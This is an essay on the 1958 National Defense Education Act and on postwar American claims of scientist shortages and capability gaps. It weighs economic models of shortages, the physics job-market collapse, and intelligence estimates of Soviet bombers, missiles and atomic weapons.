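Kaiser also calls the Act the first significant federal aid to education in a century, since the Morrill Act of 1862 gave land to found colleges. Federal Education Policy's *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (2011) makes a narrower claim, that it was the first major federal move into school curricula since Congress began funding vocational courses in 1917. The House committee cited both earlier laws as precedents. The government had also just sent more than two million veterans to college. The Act was new in giving federal money to ordinary academic subjects in ordinary schools.

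### How much the count mattered

The historian Barbara Barksdale Clowse studied the Act's passage in *Brainpower for the Cold War* (1981). She concluded, in words that Kaiser quotes, that the Act's supporters were "willing to strain the evidence to establish a new policy", and that they used Sputnik as a "Trojan horse" to bring federal aid into education.

The dates support her. Supporters of federal aid to schools repeatedly brought bills to Congress between 1947 and 1957 and lost every time, largely because of disputes over race, religious schools and federal control. The case for the fellowships also predates Sputnik. The House committee took its figures on college teachers from a presidential committee that had delivered its second report ten weeks before the launch. According to *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration*, Eisenhower had been interested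 in the nation's supply of trained people since at least 1947, when he met the economist Eli Ginzberg.

The Act was also too small and too poorly targeted to close the gap that people were talking about. DeWitt would soon put the Soviet lead at 100,000 graduates a year, while the committee proposed 1,500 graduate fellowships a year for future college teachers. The scholarships, which were to give special consideration to applicants strong in science, mathematics or languages, would have come closest to addressing the gap, but Congress removed them.

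The House Committee on Education and Labor argued for the bill title by title without comparing the numbers of Soviet and American graduates, although Kaiser traced that ratio through newspapers, speeches and radio talks. The committee did refer to the "forces of totalitarianism" and praise Soviet language teaching.

A minority of the committee did discuss manpower, but argued that there was no shortage. They blamed the belief that there was one on "Government propaganda", and cited economists who had found engineers' pay slipping behind other workers'. They also pointed out that engineering enrolment had risen from 165,637 in 1951 to 297,077 in 1957. They understated this as a 70 percent increase, when it was 79 percent. Engineering enrolment was already recovering from the slump of the early 1950s before Congress acted.

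Rising enrolments also supported the majority's case. Colleges expected to have twice as many students by 1970, which was a good reason to train more teachers with doctorates regardless of what the Soviet Union was doing.

The Soviet manpower count probably mattered as well as Sputnik. The obvious response to a satellite is to build a better rocket, but Americans also blamed their schools. Life ran a series called "Crisis in Education" over five issues. Newspapers and magazines had spent three years telling Americans that Soviet education was overtaking theirs, and this must have made a school bill seem like a sensible response to Sputnik. In Britain, Sputnik set off no special expansion, and physics doctorates kept growing at the same rate as doctorates in general.

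The manpower count probably helped prepare the way for the Act. It had not been enough to pass a law before Sputnik, and after the launch the bill's passage no longer depended on the count's accuracy. This also explains why corrections had so little effect. The minority's attack on the shortage claim was in print seven weeks before Eisenhower signed the Act, but the bill's supporters could ignore it because teachers, laboratories and student loans were worth funding for other reasons. In the declaration of policy in the *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (1958), the U.S. Congress said that the "present emergency" demanded more educational opportunity.

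### Did a false alarm produce a good law?

One can defend the Act while accepting that the ratio behind it was misleading. It cost little compared with defence spending, and it paid for things that schools and colleges needed and that Congress had refused for ten years to fund on their merits.

The loans are the best evidence for this view. *The National Defense Education Act of 1958* (Flattau, Bracken and colleagues, 2005), which the White House science office commissioned, examined four of the Act's main programmes. It concluded that they had contributed to upward trends while in force, and had enabled students from a wider range of income levels to attend and finish college. Enrolments were already rising, so it is hard to say how much of the trend the Act caused. But the finding about income is plausible, since so many students attended colleges that had no money to lend.

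The scholarships Eisenhower wanted would probably have done less, so Congress may have improved the Act by dropping them. Federal money would mostly have gone to students who did not need it to enrol. The president of the National Merit Scholarship programme testified that about 97 percent of the country's top 7,500 students, and 95 percent of the next 7,500, were already in college.

Claims about the Act's effect on schools are weaker, whether they credit it or fault it. The commentator whom Physics Today quotes thinks the real payoff was a "generation of 1958", for whom school suddenly became harder and more scientific. He says that some people identify the Act with curriculum reform such as the Physical Science Study Committee's new high-school physics course. But that committee was already at work before the Act, and the House minority quoted its director from a November 1957 magazine.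 Coulson (2011), in *A Teaching Moment on Sputnik*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, says that pupils' achievement fell after the Act passed. Average achievement can fall for many reasons, including a wider range of pupils staying in school and taking the tests, so a decline after 1958 is weak evidence of whether laboratory equipment helped.

People most often credit the alarm with the growth of physics, but the Act can't explain how that growth began. A physics doctorate took about five years, so most people who earned one in the first years after Sputnik had started before the launch. The Act's first fellows could not have finished their three years of support until 1962. The number of Americans with doctorates in science and engineering rose by 61,000 between 1950 and 1963, but at most 2,500 fellows, in all subjects, could have finished by then.

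Military money had also supported nearly all physics graduate students since the war, according to Kaiser. In 1954 defence agencies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, provided 98 percent of the funding for basic research in physics. Some of the new fellowships probably replaced this money without adding students.

The comparison with a bubble is weakest here. In a bubble, rising prices create more enthusiasm, whereas more American physicists should have calmed people who feared a shortage. Feedback could still have worked through the universities. The Act paid them up to $2,500 a year for each fellow in a new or expanded graduate programme, and the number of universities awarding physics doctorates rose from 78 in 1960 to 148 in 1970. Each new department then had its own reasons to want more students. On this account, the Act helped build capacity that the country found hard to use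 when jobs ran out around 1970.

### What it cost

If the aim was to match the Soviet Union, the alarm sent people into the wrong field. The Soviet lead was in engineers, not physicists, yet physics grew faster than any other American field after the war. American physics doctorates then fell by 47 percent between their peak in 1971 and 1980. The Act was only partly to blame, because its fellowships were open to every subject. Military funding was more to blame, along with the general belief, which the physicists encouraged, that the contest with the Soviet Union depended on them.

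The boom also made poor use of women. The House minority quoted an estimate that, in the top quarter of high-school graduates by ability, about three quarters of the boys and three fifths of the girls went to college, so more talent was wasted among girls. Yet Kaiser shows that physics departments became more male as they expanded. Women had earned about a sixth of physics bachelor's degrees in the 1930s, but earned only about 4 percent after the war. Congress declared in the Act that national security required the fullest development of the minds of "young men and women", but none of the programmes in the committee's plan was aimed at girls.

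The damage to trust is harder to measure. Students who took loans had to sign a loyalty oath and disclaim subversive beliefs, and Harvard and Yale left the loan programme in 1959 in protest at the disclaimer. These conditions resulted from passing an education law as a defence measure. Opponents who had warned that a temporary programme would become permanent were largely right. The Act became a model for the much bigger school aid law of 1965, and the federal government has funded schools ever since. Supporters of federal aid will count that as the main benefit of the false alarm, but people who accepted Eisenhower's assurance that the programme would last four years had reason to feel tricked, whatever the merits of the spending.

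Politicians continued to make this kind of argument long after the episode. Wang recounts in *Sputnik Moments* that in January 2011 President Barack Obama called for investment in science and education at a level "not seen since the height of the space race". By then Americans were worried about the rise of China and India.

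## Whether the United States was short of scientists

A manpower gap is a difference between two countries in the number of scientists and engineers they have. A shortage exists within one country, when employers want to hire more scientists and engineers than they can find at the going wage, and its signs are rising pay and unfilled posts. Either can occur without the other, so a country with half as many engineers as its rival may still have engineers out of work.

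Americans in the 1950s often reasoned that if the Soviet Union was graduating twice as many engineers, the United States must have too few. But when Eisenhower signed the NDEA in September 1958, the country was coming out of a recession in which some engineers had lost their jobs. Hardin asked in Air & Space Forces Magazine that month how engineers could lose their jobs during a shortage, and answered that nobody really knew how many scientists and engineers employers needed. He still thought demand exceeded supply.

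A government that fears a rival may want more scientists even when there is no shortage, because the labour market reflects only the work that someone is already paying for. In that case the government has to pay for jobs as well as scholarships.

### What engineers' pay showed

The economists David Blank and George Stigler used pay to test the shortage claim. The National Science Foundation funded their work but took no part in it. The argument of Blank and Stigler (1957), in *The Demand and Supply of Scientific Personnel*, runs as follows:

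1. If employers want more engineers than they can find at current pay, some posts stay empty.
2. Firms with empty posts offer more money, to win engineers from other firms and attract new people to the profession.
3. Engineers' pay therefore rises faster than pay in other occupations.
4. If it does not, supply has kept up with demand.

Murray Rothbard, a libertarian economist who opposed federal aid to science, summarised their results in the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*. Since 1939 engineers' pay had fallen relative to that of doctors, dentists, lawyers, factory workers, clergymen, pharmacists and schoolteachers. After 1950, when the Korean War suddenly raised the demand for engineers, their pay rose no faster than other people's, and after 1952 it rose more slowly.

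The comparison with factory workers is weak evidence on its own, since manual wages gained on most salaries in the 1940s. Medical schools limited entry, so a shortage of doctors may have raised their pay. But neither point explains why clergymen did better than engineers.

Rothbard also took the growth of the profession as a sign that there was no shortage. Blank and Stigler calculated in their opening chapter, *A General View of the Technological Professions*, that the number of engineers and chemists had grown 17 times as fast as the labour force between 1870 and 1950. This growth doesn't rule out a shortage, because demand may have grown even faster. According to Hardin, industry employed one engineer for every 250 workers in 1900 and one for every 50 in 1950.

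The chapter has better evidence on where new engineers came from. About 333,000 people became engineers between 1940 and 1950, but engineering schools graduated only 192,100. Most of the others had learned on the job. About three in ten of the engineering graduates in the 1940 labour force were working outside the profession. Employers could also find engineers by promoting technicians or trying to recruit these graduates back, and a count of new degrees leaves out both sources. Hardin doubted that many graduates would return, because sales and management paid better and the graduates' technical skills were out of date.

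The newspaper columns of technical vacancies that had alarmed Price are weaker evidence of a shortage than they look. Defence contractors bought nine tenths of the advertising space for engineers, and the government reimbursed their recruiting costs in full. Hardin wrote that some firms also hired engineers they did not yet need, to look capable enough to win a contract.

The pay test is also weaker for defence contractors, because the Air Force reviewed the salaries they paid and made them justify every raise. They could advertise at the government's expense but could not easily pay more, so defence work could have had a real shortage that barely showed in pay. Rothbard accepted that there might have been a slight one.

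He went too far in arguing that federal aid to science students would make a shortage worse. More graduates would lower pay, and some scientists would leave for other work, as he said. But employers would hire more scientists at the lower wage, so the number working as scientists would normally rise.

### How a shortage can last

Blank and Stigler's test works best if employers raise pay quickly. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, studied what happens when they don't. Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958), in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, asked whether there had been a shortage and in what sense one could exist. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, developed an answer:

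1. Demand for engineers rises, and some posts stay empty.
2. Employers raise pay, but slowly. A firm has to notice the problem, approve a higher salary and usually give raises to the engineers it already has.
3. By the time pay reaches the level that would have filled the original posts, demand has risen again.
4. The shortage therefore lasts as long as demand keeps growing, and pay rises the whole time.

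Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics for many linked markets, such as those for chemical engineers, physicists and mathematicians, who can partly replace one another. The version for a single market is simple. Let *X* be the number of unfilled posts and *p* the yearly salary. Suppose that demand at constant pay grows by *e* posts a year, that each extra dollar of pay removes *m* unfilled posts, and that employers raise pay by *k* dollars a year for each unfilled post. Then

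$$\frac{dp}{dt} = kX \qquad \frac{dX}{dt} = e - mkX$$

The shortage grows until it reaches *e*/(*mk*), and from then on pay rises by *e*/*m* dollars a year.

Suppose that demand grows by 1,000 posts a year, that each extra dollar of pay removes five unfilled posts, and that employers raise pay each year by ten cents for every unfilled post. The shortage grows from zero to 1,000, then 1,500, then 1,750, and levels off at 2,000, while the yearly raise climbs towards $200. If employers raised pay by twenty cents per unfilled post instead, the shortage would level off at 1,000, but the yearly raise would still reach $200.

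How fast pay rises is therefore a poor measure of the size of a long-running shortage. Raises are also smallest at the start, when the shortage is growing fastest, so modest raises after 1950 are compatible with a real shortage.

A long fall in relative pay is much harder to explain with Arrow's model. He took it as an observed fact that the United States had been short of engineers and scientists for most of the years since the war. His model shows how such a shortage could have arisen, but Blank and Stigler's figures suggest that there was mostly no shortage, at least outside defence work.

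The model also implies that this kind of shortage disappears once demand stops growing. In the example, 2,000 unfilled posts would become 1,000 after one year and 500 after two. A student who entered college because of the shortage would then still have at least two years of study left.

### Students who respond too late

Economists use the cobweb model to describe what happens when students choose a field based on current pay but graduate years later. The model is named for the pattern it traces on a graph of pay against the number of workers.

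In a simplified example, a profession has 10,000 graduates a year, each starting on $10,000. Training takes five years. Every extra dollar of starting pay attracts one more student, and each additional graduate lowers everyone's starting pay by 80 cents. A new government programme then raises the pay employers will offer by $3,600 at any number of graduates.

| Year | Graduates | Starting pay |
|---|---|---|
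| 0 | 10,000 | $13,600 |
| 5 | 13,600 | $10,720 |
| 10 | 10,720 | $13,024 |
| 15 | 13,024 | $11,181 |
| 20 | 11,181 | $12,655 |

The market would balance at 12,000 graduates earning $12,000 each, but it keeps overshooting because each class responds to the pay its predecessors received. If the government cancelled the programme in year 5, just as 13,600 graduates arrived, starting pay would fall to $7,120, well below where it began.

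Real students also consider their prospects, and later versions of the model use expected pay instead of current pay. According to Kaiser, neither version has accurately predicted the supply of American scientists and engineers. With five years of training, the simple model implies a peak roughly every ten years, but American physics doctorates peaked in 1971 and not again until the 1990s. Changes in federal spending explain those dates better, although students' delayed responses probably made the swings larger.

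### The collapse of the physics job market

In 1963 the placement register of the American Institute of Physics had 449 people looking for work and 514 jobs. By 1968 there were nearly four physicists for each job, and in 1971 there were 1,053 for 53 jobs, or about 20 for each. The register covered only people and employers who used the institute's service, so its figures cannot be used to calculate an unemployment rate, but the change over those eight years was unusually large for any profession.

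The causes included the expansion of physics, the Vietnam War and cuts in federal budgets. The register's figures give a rough idea of how much the expansion contributed. Between 1963 and 1971 the number of job seekers multiplied by 2.3, while the number of jobs fell to about a tenth of its former level:

$$\frac{1053}{449} \approx 2.3 \qquad \frac{514}{53} \approx 9.7$$

The loss of jobs therefore did much more damage than the growth in the number of physicists. If only 449 people had been looking for work in 1971, as in 1963, there would still have been more than eight of them for each job. The effect of the expansion was probably smaller than 2.3, because some of those looking for work in 1971 were still looking only because they had failed to find it earlier.

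The jobs disappeared mainly because government funding fell. The Defense Department's internal auditors questioned whether basic research on campuses had been worth the money. Better relations with the Soviet Union, inflation and a weak economy led to further cuts in defence and education spending. The Apollo programme, which employed 400,000 people at its peak, was also winding down. Harris (2014), in *Scientific booms and busts*, points out that some of the scientists who lost out had been hearing about shortages in their fields since they were teenagers.

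The Vietnam War contributed to the budget cuts by making military research unpopular, and protesters often targeted physics laboratories. The war also reduced the number of students, because the government withdrew the draft deferments that had kept young scientists in class for twenty years. Losing the deferments reduced the supply of future physicists, so it cannot explain the lack of jobs.

The draft cannot explain why doctorates fell more in physics than in other fields. They fell 47 percent in physics, compared with 42 percent in mathematics, 31 percent in chemistry and 30 percent in engineering. The draft took men from all of these subjects, but physics depended unusually heavily on military money. History did not depend on military money, yet its doctorates fell 39 percent, so part of the decline came from universities that had stopped growing and needed fewer teachers.

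Scientists really were scarce by the 1960s, partly because the government had responded to the earlier alarm by spending heavily on research and higher education. Universities were competing for mathematicians because they were opening doctoral programmes and enlarging departments. Starting pay for new mathematics PhDs in universities and industry peaked in 1970 and had not recovered by the late 1980s, according to The Scientist's *Salaries on Rise for New Math PhDs*.

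### The shortfall of 675,000

Physics recovered in the 1980s, when President Ronald Reagan increased military spending and Americans began to worry about Japanese competition. From 1986, the director of the National Science Foundation and his colleagues warned that the United States would have 675,000 too few scientists and engineers by 2010.

The foundation's Policy Research and Analysis division produced the figure. Its analysts took the number of young Americans, which was about to fall, and estimated how many would earn degrees in natural science and engineering. They then added up how far each year's total would be below the mid-1980s level. The shortfall of 675,000 over 24 years averages about 28,000 degrees a year.

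The calculation measured a shortfall against past output and did not include demand, so it could not show a shortage. By the same method, a town that trained ten blacksmiths last year and nine this year is one blacksmith short, even if it has no work for blacksmiths. The figure should have been labelled a projected fall in degrees, which might have been a reasonable thing to worry about.

Before critics challenged the figure, it had helped win generous federal spending. Then the Cold War ended and jobs became scarce. Kaiser reports double-digit unemployment among PhD-level scientists and mathematicians. That rate can only apply to new graduates, because unemployment among all Americans with science doctorates stayed at around 2 percent. The arrival of Soviet émigrés made it even harder for new mathematicians to find work. The number of physics doctorates awarded each year fell 26 percent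 from its 1990s peak to 2002.

In April 1992 a House subcommittee chaired by Howard Wolpe, a Michigan Democrat, held a hearing on the projection. Angry exchanges in Congress eventually led to the closing of the division that had produced it. Although defenders could fairly say that nobody had foreseen the Soviet collapse, the projection included no estimate of jobs, so it could have been right about a shortage only by luck.

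Eric Weinstein, in an essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, accuses the foundation and other scientific bodies of siding with employers, who gain when a large supply of scientists keeps wages low. The evidence that the method was bad is much stronger than the evidence for this motive. Officials who wanted a larger science budget had reason to like the number without thinking about wages.

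### Teitelbaum's five cycles

In *Falling Behind?* (2014), Michael Teitelbaum, a demographer at Harvard Law School, identified five such cycles since the Second World War: in the early Cold War, after Sputnik, during the Reagan defence build-up, in information technology in the 1990s, and in biomedical research from the late 1990s.

Ivanchev (2019) summarises the cycle in *Are U.S. scientists and engineers in short supply?* as having three stages and lasting ten to twenty years. First, officials or industry leaders warn of a shortage. Congress then increases research money, training or visas for skilled workers. Finally, the growth stops, leaving too many trained people for the jobs available. Students then avoid the field, which sets up the next alarm. The government led the Cold War alarms for national security reasons, while companies, universities and campaigners for immigration led the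 later ones.

The biomedical cycle shows most clearly how funding can create a surplus of scientists. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003. Universities used the grants to take on more doctoral students and junior researchers, who then needed grants of their own. When the budget stopped growing, far more applicants were competing for about the same amount of money. By 2012 an applicant's chance of winning a major grant was lower than before the doubling.

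Rush Holt (2015), a physicist and former congressman who reviewed Teitelbaum's book for Physics Today, accepted that the alarms rested on poor methods but thought many of their recommendations might still make sense, such as teaching the best students better and closing gaps in school achievement. He is right, and the same is true of the NDEA's student loans. But good reasons for the spending don't show that there was a shortage, and a promise of plentiful jobs can harm the students who believe it.

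A reviewer for the Cato Institute complained that Teitelbaum worried too much about the pay of American scientists. He argued that American taxpayers and consumers gain if foreign scientists do the work for less. He also objected that Teitelbaum accepts federal funding of science and only wants it to grow more smoothly. According to the review, Teitelbaum's book documents that scientists' pay never rose relative to other occupations the way it would in a shortage. The 1970 peak in mathematicians' pay makes "never" seem too strong, though that figure adjusts for inflation and doesn't compare mathematicians with other professions.

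Harris pointed out that in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the wolf eventually comes. Teitelbaum concedes that past false alarms do not prove that current ones, including the alarm over Chinese and Indian engineers, are false. Harris also found Teitelbaum's data patchy and sometimes out of date. Teitelbaum reported that lawyers earned about 50 percent more than PhD scientists from 2006 to 2008, but a glut of law graduates soon made that figure implausible.

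A bust also does not necessarily show that the boom was a mistake. Apollo put people on the Moon, and its engineers would have needed new jobs afterwards even if every forecast had been perfect. The book also covers only alarms that led to booms, so its cases cannot show how often warnings of a shortage are wrong.

### Why the forecasts failed

A National Research Council panel reviewed the forecasting models in 2000 and concluded that "accurate forecasts have not been produced" (quoted in Kaiser). It noted that people had been trying to produce them since the 1950s.

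The sceptics' forecasts were also wrong. In *Supply and Demand for Mathematicians and Physicists*, the economists Blank and Stigler predicted that colleges would have about 3.5 million students in 1965 and saw no serious difficulty in finding people to teach them. That year about 5.9 million enrolled. Following the economists' forecast would have meant training too few mathematicians for the 1960s. The alarmists of the late 1960s made the opposite mistake, and relying on them would have produced too many for the 1970s.

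Demand for scientists is especially hard to forecast because their training takes so long. To judge their job prospects, a student starting a physics doctorate in 1965 would have needed to know the defence budget for 1970. The Scientist's *Supply and Demand for Scientists* made a similar point in the Reagan years, when demand for physicists depended heavily on whether Congress kept funding the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield. Better statistics would have helped, but no labour-market model can predict what a future Congress will fund.

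For this reason the RAND paper *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?* (Butz, Bloom and colleagues, 2003) warned against increasing the supply of scientists without also increasing the number of jobs at least ten years ahead. Teitelbaum wanted funding to grow gradually and students to have honest information about their prospects before starting a doctorate.

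## Other claims of a gap, and how they turned out

The ratio of two to three Soviet graduates for every American was misleading, but one bad claim doesn't show that claims of a gap are usually bad. Americans also estimated rivals' bombers, missiles, atomic research and biological weapons, and in 2005 they counted China's and India's engineers. Some of these estimates were far too high, while others missed most of what the rival was doing.

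### Bombers

In 1954 American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. At an air display in 1955, Soviet pilots apparently flew the same ten Bison bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20 of the bombers, which seemed able to reach the United States. By the usual rules of thumb, seeing 20 meant that up to 40 were in service. Analysts had very little evidence from the factories and concluded that a crash programme was under way, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*.

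By 1957 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960, but a year later they expected only 100 to 200, according to *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bison jet bombers and kept about 100 propeller-driven Bears, its other heavy bomber. The forecast made before the air display was the most accurate one for jets.

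In July 1956 American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases and found no Bison bombers at any of them. The White House relied on the photographs in refusing the Air Force more B-52s, according to the CANDE Museum's *Metz, France*, but it kept the photographs secret, so the argument continued. Official forecasts of Soviet bomber numbers also stayed high for more than a year, probably because they depended partly on what analysts thought Soviet leaders would want.

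### Missiles

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) could carry a nuclear warhead from Soviet territory to the United States. In December 1957, two months after Sputnik, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 of them sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 they forecast 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961, but in September 1961 they put the actual number at 10 to 25. Howard Stoertz, the CIA official who reviewed the episode in the agency's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), thought even that was somewhat high.

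The 1957 figure described what the Soviet Union could do. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* quotes Defense Secretary Thomas Gates telling Congress that such figures "dealt with theoretical Soviet capability". Such a forecast is hard to disprove, because a country that builds ten missiles may still have been able to build 500. The 1960 forecast described what Soviet leaders would probably do, and it was still at least five times too high.

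The analysts knew a lot about the missile itself because they could monitor its test flights. But in February 1961 Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimates, admitted in a note that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but thought the threat too important for that. His analysts reasoned that not finding deployed missiles did not mean there were none. This was sensible while they could see so little of the country, but it meant that a search that found nothing could hardly lower the estimate.

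This changed with the first American photographic satellites, code-named Corona, which operated from August 1960 until 1972, according to the National Security Archive. Analysts learned that launch sites in the field looked much like the ones at the Soviet test range, so they knew what to look for. By September 1961 they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They identified five confirmed or possible sites, two of them in places they had never suspected, and found that many suspected places were empty. The likely reason for so few sites, according to the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the published text of that month's estimate, is that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first, cumbersome ICBMs and wait for a better model.

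The agencies then made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet force. In March 1963 they saw no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match American numbers, according to the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963). By 1972, when an arms agreement froze both forces, the Soviet Union had about 1,600 ICBM launchers built or under construction and the United States had 1,054. The Soviet Union did take the lead in missiles, but about ten years later than forecast. The estimates of the 1960s were too low by about as many launchers as those of the 1950s had been too high, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*.

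### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and refugee physicists soon feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. According to Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl's *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists), this fear was the main motive for most of the scientists who pressed for the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme.

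In June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The Americans got good evidence of this only in November 1944, when a team following the Allied armies found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. The evidence changed little, because the Manhattan Project was by then nearly complete and the United States was still fighting Japan. Joseph Rotblat was one of very few scientists who left the project.

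Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, writes in passing that the physicist Werner Heisenberg was on the verge of building an atomic bomb when the Americans captured him. This is very hard to believe, since German physicists had never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

Germany was not racing to build the bomb, but Belfield and Ruhl accept that the American scientists were right to press for it in 1942, given what they knew. The project cost 0.4 percent of American output in 1944, a modest price for insurance against a German monopoly.

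### The Soviet bomb of 1949

In October 1946 the CIA's analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could produce an atomic bomb some time between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, after more work, their estimate was worse, with mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb five days later.

According to Steury, a CIA historian, the analysts relied too heavily on the Manhattan Project as a timetable, although Soviet scientists had help from spies and the great advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. The analysts also put too much weight on prewar geological surveys, which showed little high-grade uranium ore in the Soviet Union, and assumed that this would hold the programme back.

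The analysts had good evidence that the Soviet Union had more uranium than they assumed. From late 1946 an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States produced three to five tons of calcium a year. Calcium this pure had no use in such quantities except to extract uranium metal from ore. Shipping papers showed three rail cars of it going to a Soviet uranium plant, and the Bitterfeld plant's monthly output was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium. In June 1947 the analysts noted that this pointed to two large reactors, but they dismissed the idea because it required more uranium than they believed the Soviet Union had.

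The United States learned of the test quickly because in 1947 Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, had ordered a system to detect foreign nuclear tests. Lewis Strauss had pressed for one to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". On 3 September 1949, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters (Burr, 2009). The system had already raised 111 alerts, all from natural causes such as earthquakes. President Harry Truman announced the test on 23 September. Three days earlier, a CIA paper had again given mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

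Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told Congress that the estimate had been off by only a few months. That was roughly true of the earliest date the CIA had considered possible, but the date it had called most probable was off by nearly four years.

### Biological weapons

The secret Soviet biological weapons programme broke a treaty the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on the programme under civilian cover, along with five military sites, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Western governments learned its full size only after Vladimir Pasechnik defected and Ken Alibek, the deputy head of the main organisation, did the same in 1992.

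An earlier sign of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. Koblentz (2009), a political scientist who studies biological weapons, thinks American intelligence on the programme was better than most people believe, though it had serious problems.

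The Soviet germ warfare programme was much larger and more dangerous than Western governments had thought. But it never perfected missile warheads to deliver its weapons, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), so a complete count of its laboratories would have overstated what the weapons could do.

### Chinese and Indian engineers in 2005

In October 2005 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reported that China had graduated more than 600,000 engineers the year before, India 350,000 and the United States about 70,000. Bracey describes in *Don't believe stats on foreign engineers* how the Wall Street Journal columnist Carl Bialik tried to trace the numbers. The Chinese figure probably came from a 2002 speech by the head of a semiconductor company. Fortune magazine printed all three figures in July 2005, and the Academies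 used them, assuming Fortune had checked them.

That December, the sociologist Gary Gereffi, Vivek Wadhwa and their colleagues published a recount in a Duke University report, *Framing the Engineering Outsourcing Debate*. It found that the Chinese and Indian figures included two- and three-year courses, while the American figure covered only four-year degrees. The American figure also left out computer science and information technology, which the other two included. The Chinese education ministry's total of 644,106 included 292,569 from short courses, according to the Financial Times. Some Chinese provinces may also have counted motor mechanics as engineers.

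The Duke team counted bachelor's degrees in engineering, computer science and information technology in all three countries. The last column of the table shows those counts divided by each country's population.

| Country | Figure quoted in 2005 | Duke count of four-year degrees | Degrees per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 600,000 | 351,537 | about 270 |
| India | 350,000 | 112,000 | about 100 |
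| United States | 70,000 | 137,437 | about 470 |

The recount reduced China's lead over the United States from more than 8 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1, and it put India behind. But the 2.6 to 1 estimate may be too low. It uses a Chinese figure of 351,537, which *Where the Engineers Are*, the same team's 2007 article in Issues in Science and Technology, lists under the academic year 2002–03. The American figure is for 2003–04. For that year, the Chinese yearbooks gave 442,463, or 3.2 times the American figure. The researchers distrusted the yearbooks and preferred a second Chinese source, whose highest figure was 361,270.

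Both sources showed rapid growth. In the yearbooks, Chinese four-year degrees rose from 212,905 to 517,225 in five years, while the American total grew by less than a quarter. Quality suffered, and employers told the researchers they were comfortable hiring from only 10 to 15 Chinese universities. But the team also found that China was "racing ahead" of the United States in engineering doctorates. The critics were right about the size of the gap in 2004, but the worry about where it was heading was justified.

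According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Does the US face an engineering gap?*, the Academies cut their figures to 500,000 and 200,000 in November but kept their recommendations. The secretaries of education and commerce were still repeating the original numbers in 2006.

### Belfield and Ruhl's case for scepticism

Belfield and Ruhl use the missile gap and the German bomb to argue that governments should examine claims of a new race calmly before joining one. In both cases, they write, gifted people believed that an enemy was ahead, rushed to build a terrible weapon, and later regretted it. The rush also brought the danger closer, since the Soviet Union used spies to copy the American bomb. They extend the warning to AI, where a country can fake progress fairly easily. They think some such races are real, and they mainly recommend better intelligence.

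The evidence for the missile gap is a little weaker than they suggest. They quote Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, who recalled that the 1961 estimate gave the Soviet Union four ICBMs. The estimate actually gave 10 to 25 launchers, though four may be close to the true number. They also blame the scare for hastening American ICBMs, but Eisenhower had made these a top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. A mistaken race can have benefits, too. In Noahpinion's *Is America falling behind China in science?*, the economics writer Noah Smith credits the missile scare with the Moon landings and a boost to the American semiconductor industry.

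A bigger problem is that they chose two famous mistakes. Suppose that half of all claims of a gap are false, and that historians write about 80 percent of the false ones but only 20 percent of the true ones. The share of false claims in the history books is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 80\%$$

although a new claim is as likely to be true as false. The estimate of September 1961 is a good example. The evidence that disproved the ICBM forecast also confirmed the agencies' estimate of 250 to 300 shorter-range missile launchers, mostly within reach of Europe. Few people remember this, because the agencies had been right.

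Underestimates also become famous. The failure to foresee the 1949 Soviet atomic test was one of the main reasons the CIA abolished the office responsible. Well-known cases therefore cannot show how often claims of a gap are wrong, or whether they more often overstate the gap than understate it.

A correct warning can also look false later because somebody acted on it. Iraq had biological weapons before the Gulf War of 1991, and United Nations inspectors later dismantled what was left of the programme. When American officials accused Iraq again in 2003, every allegation they made about biological weapons was wrong, according to Koblentz.

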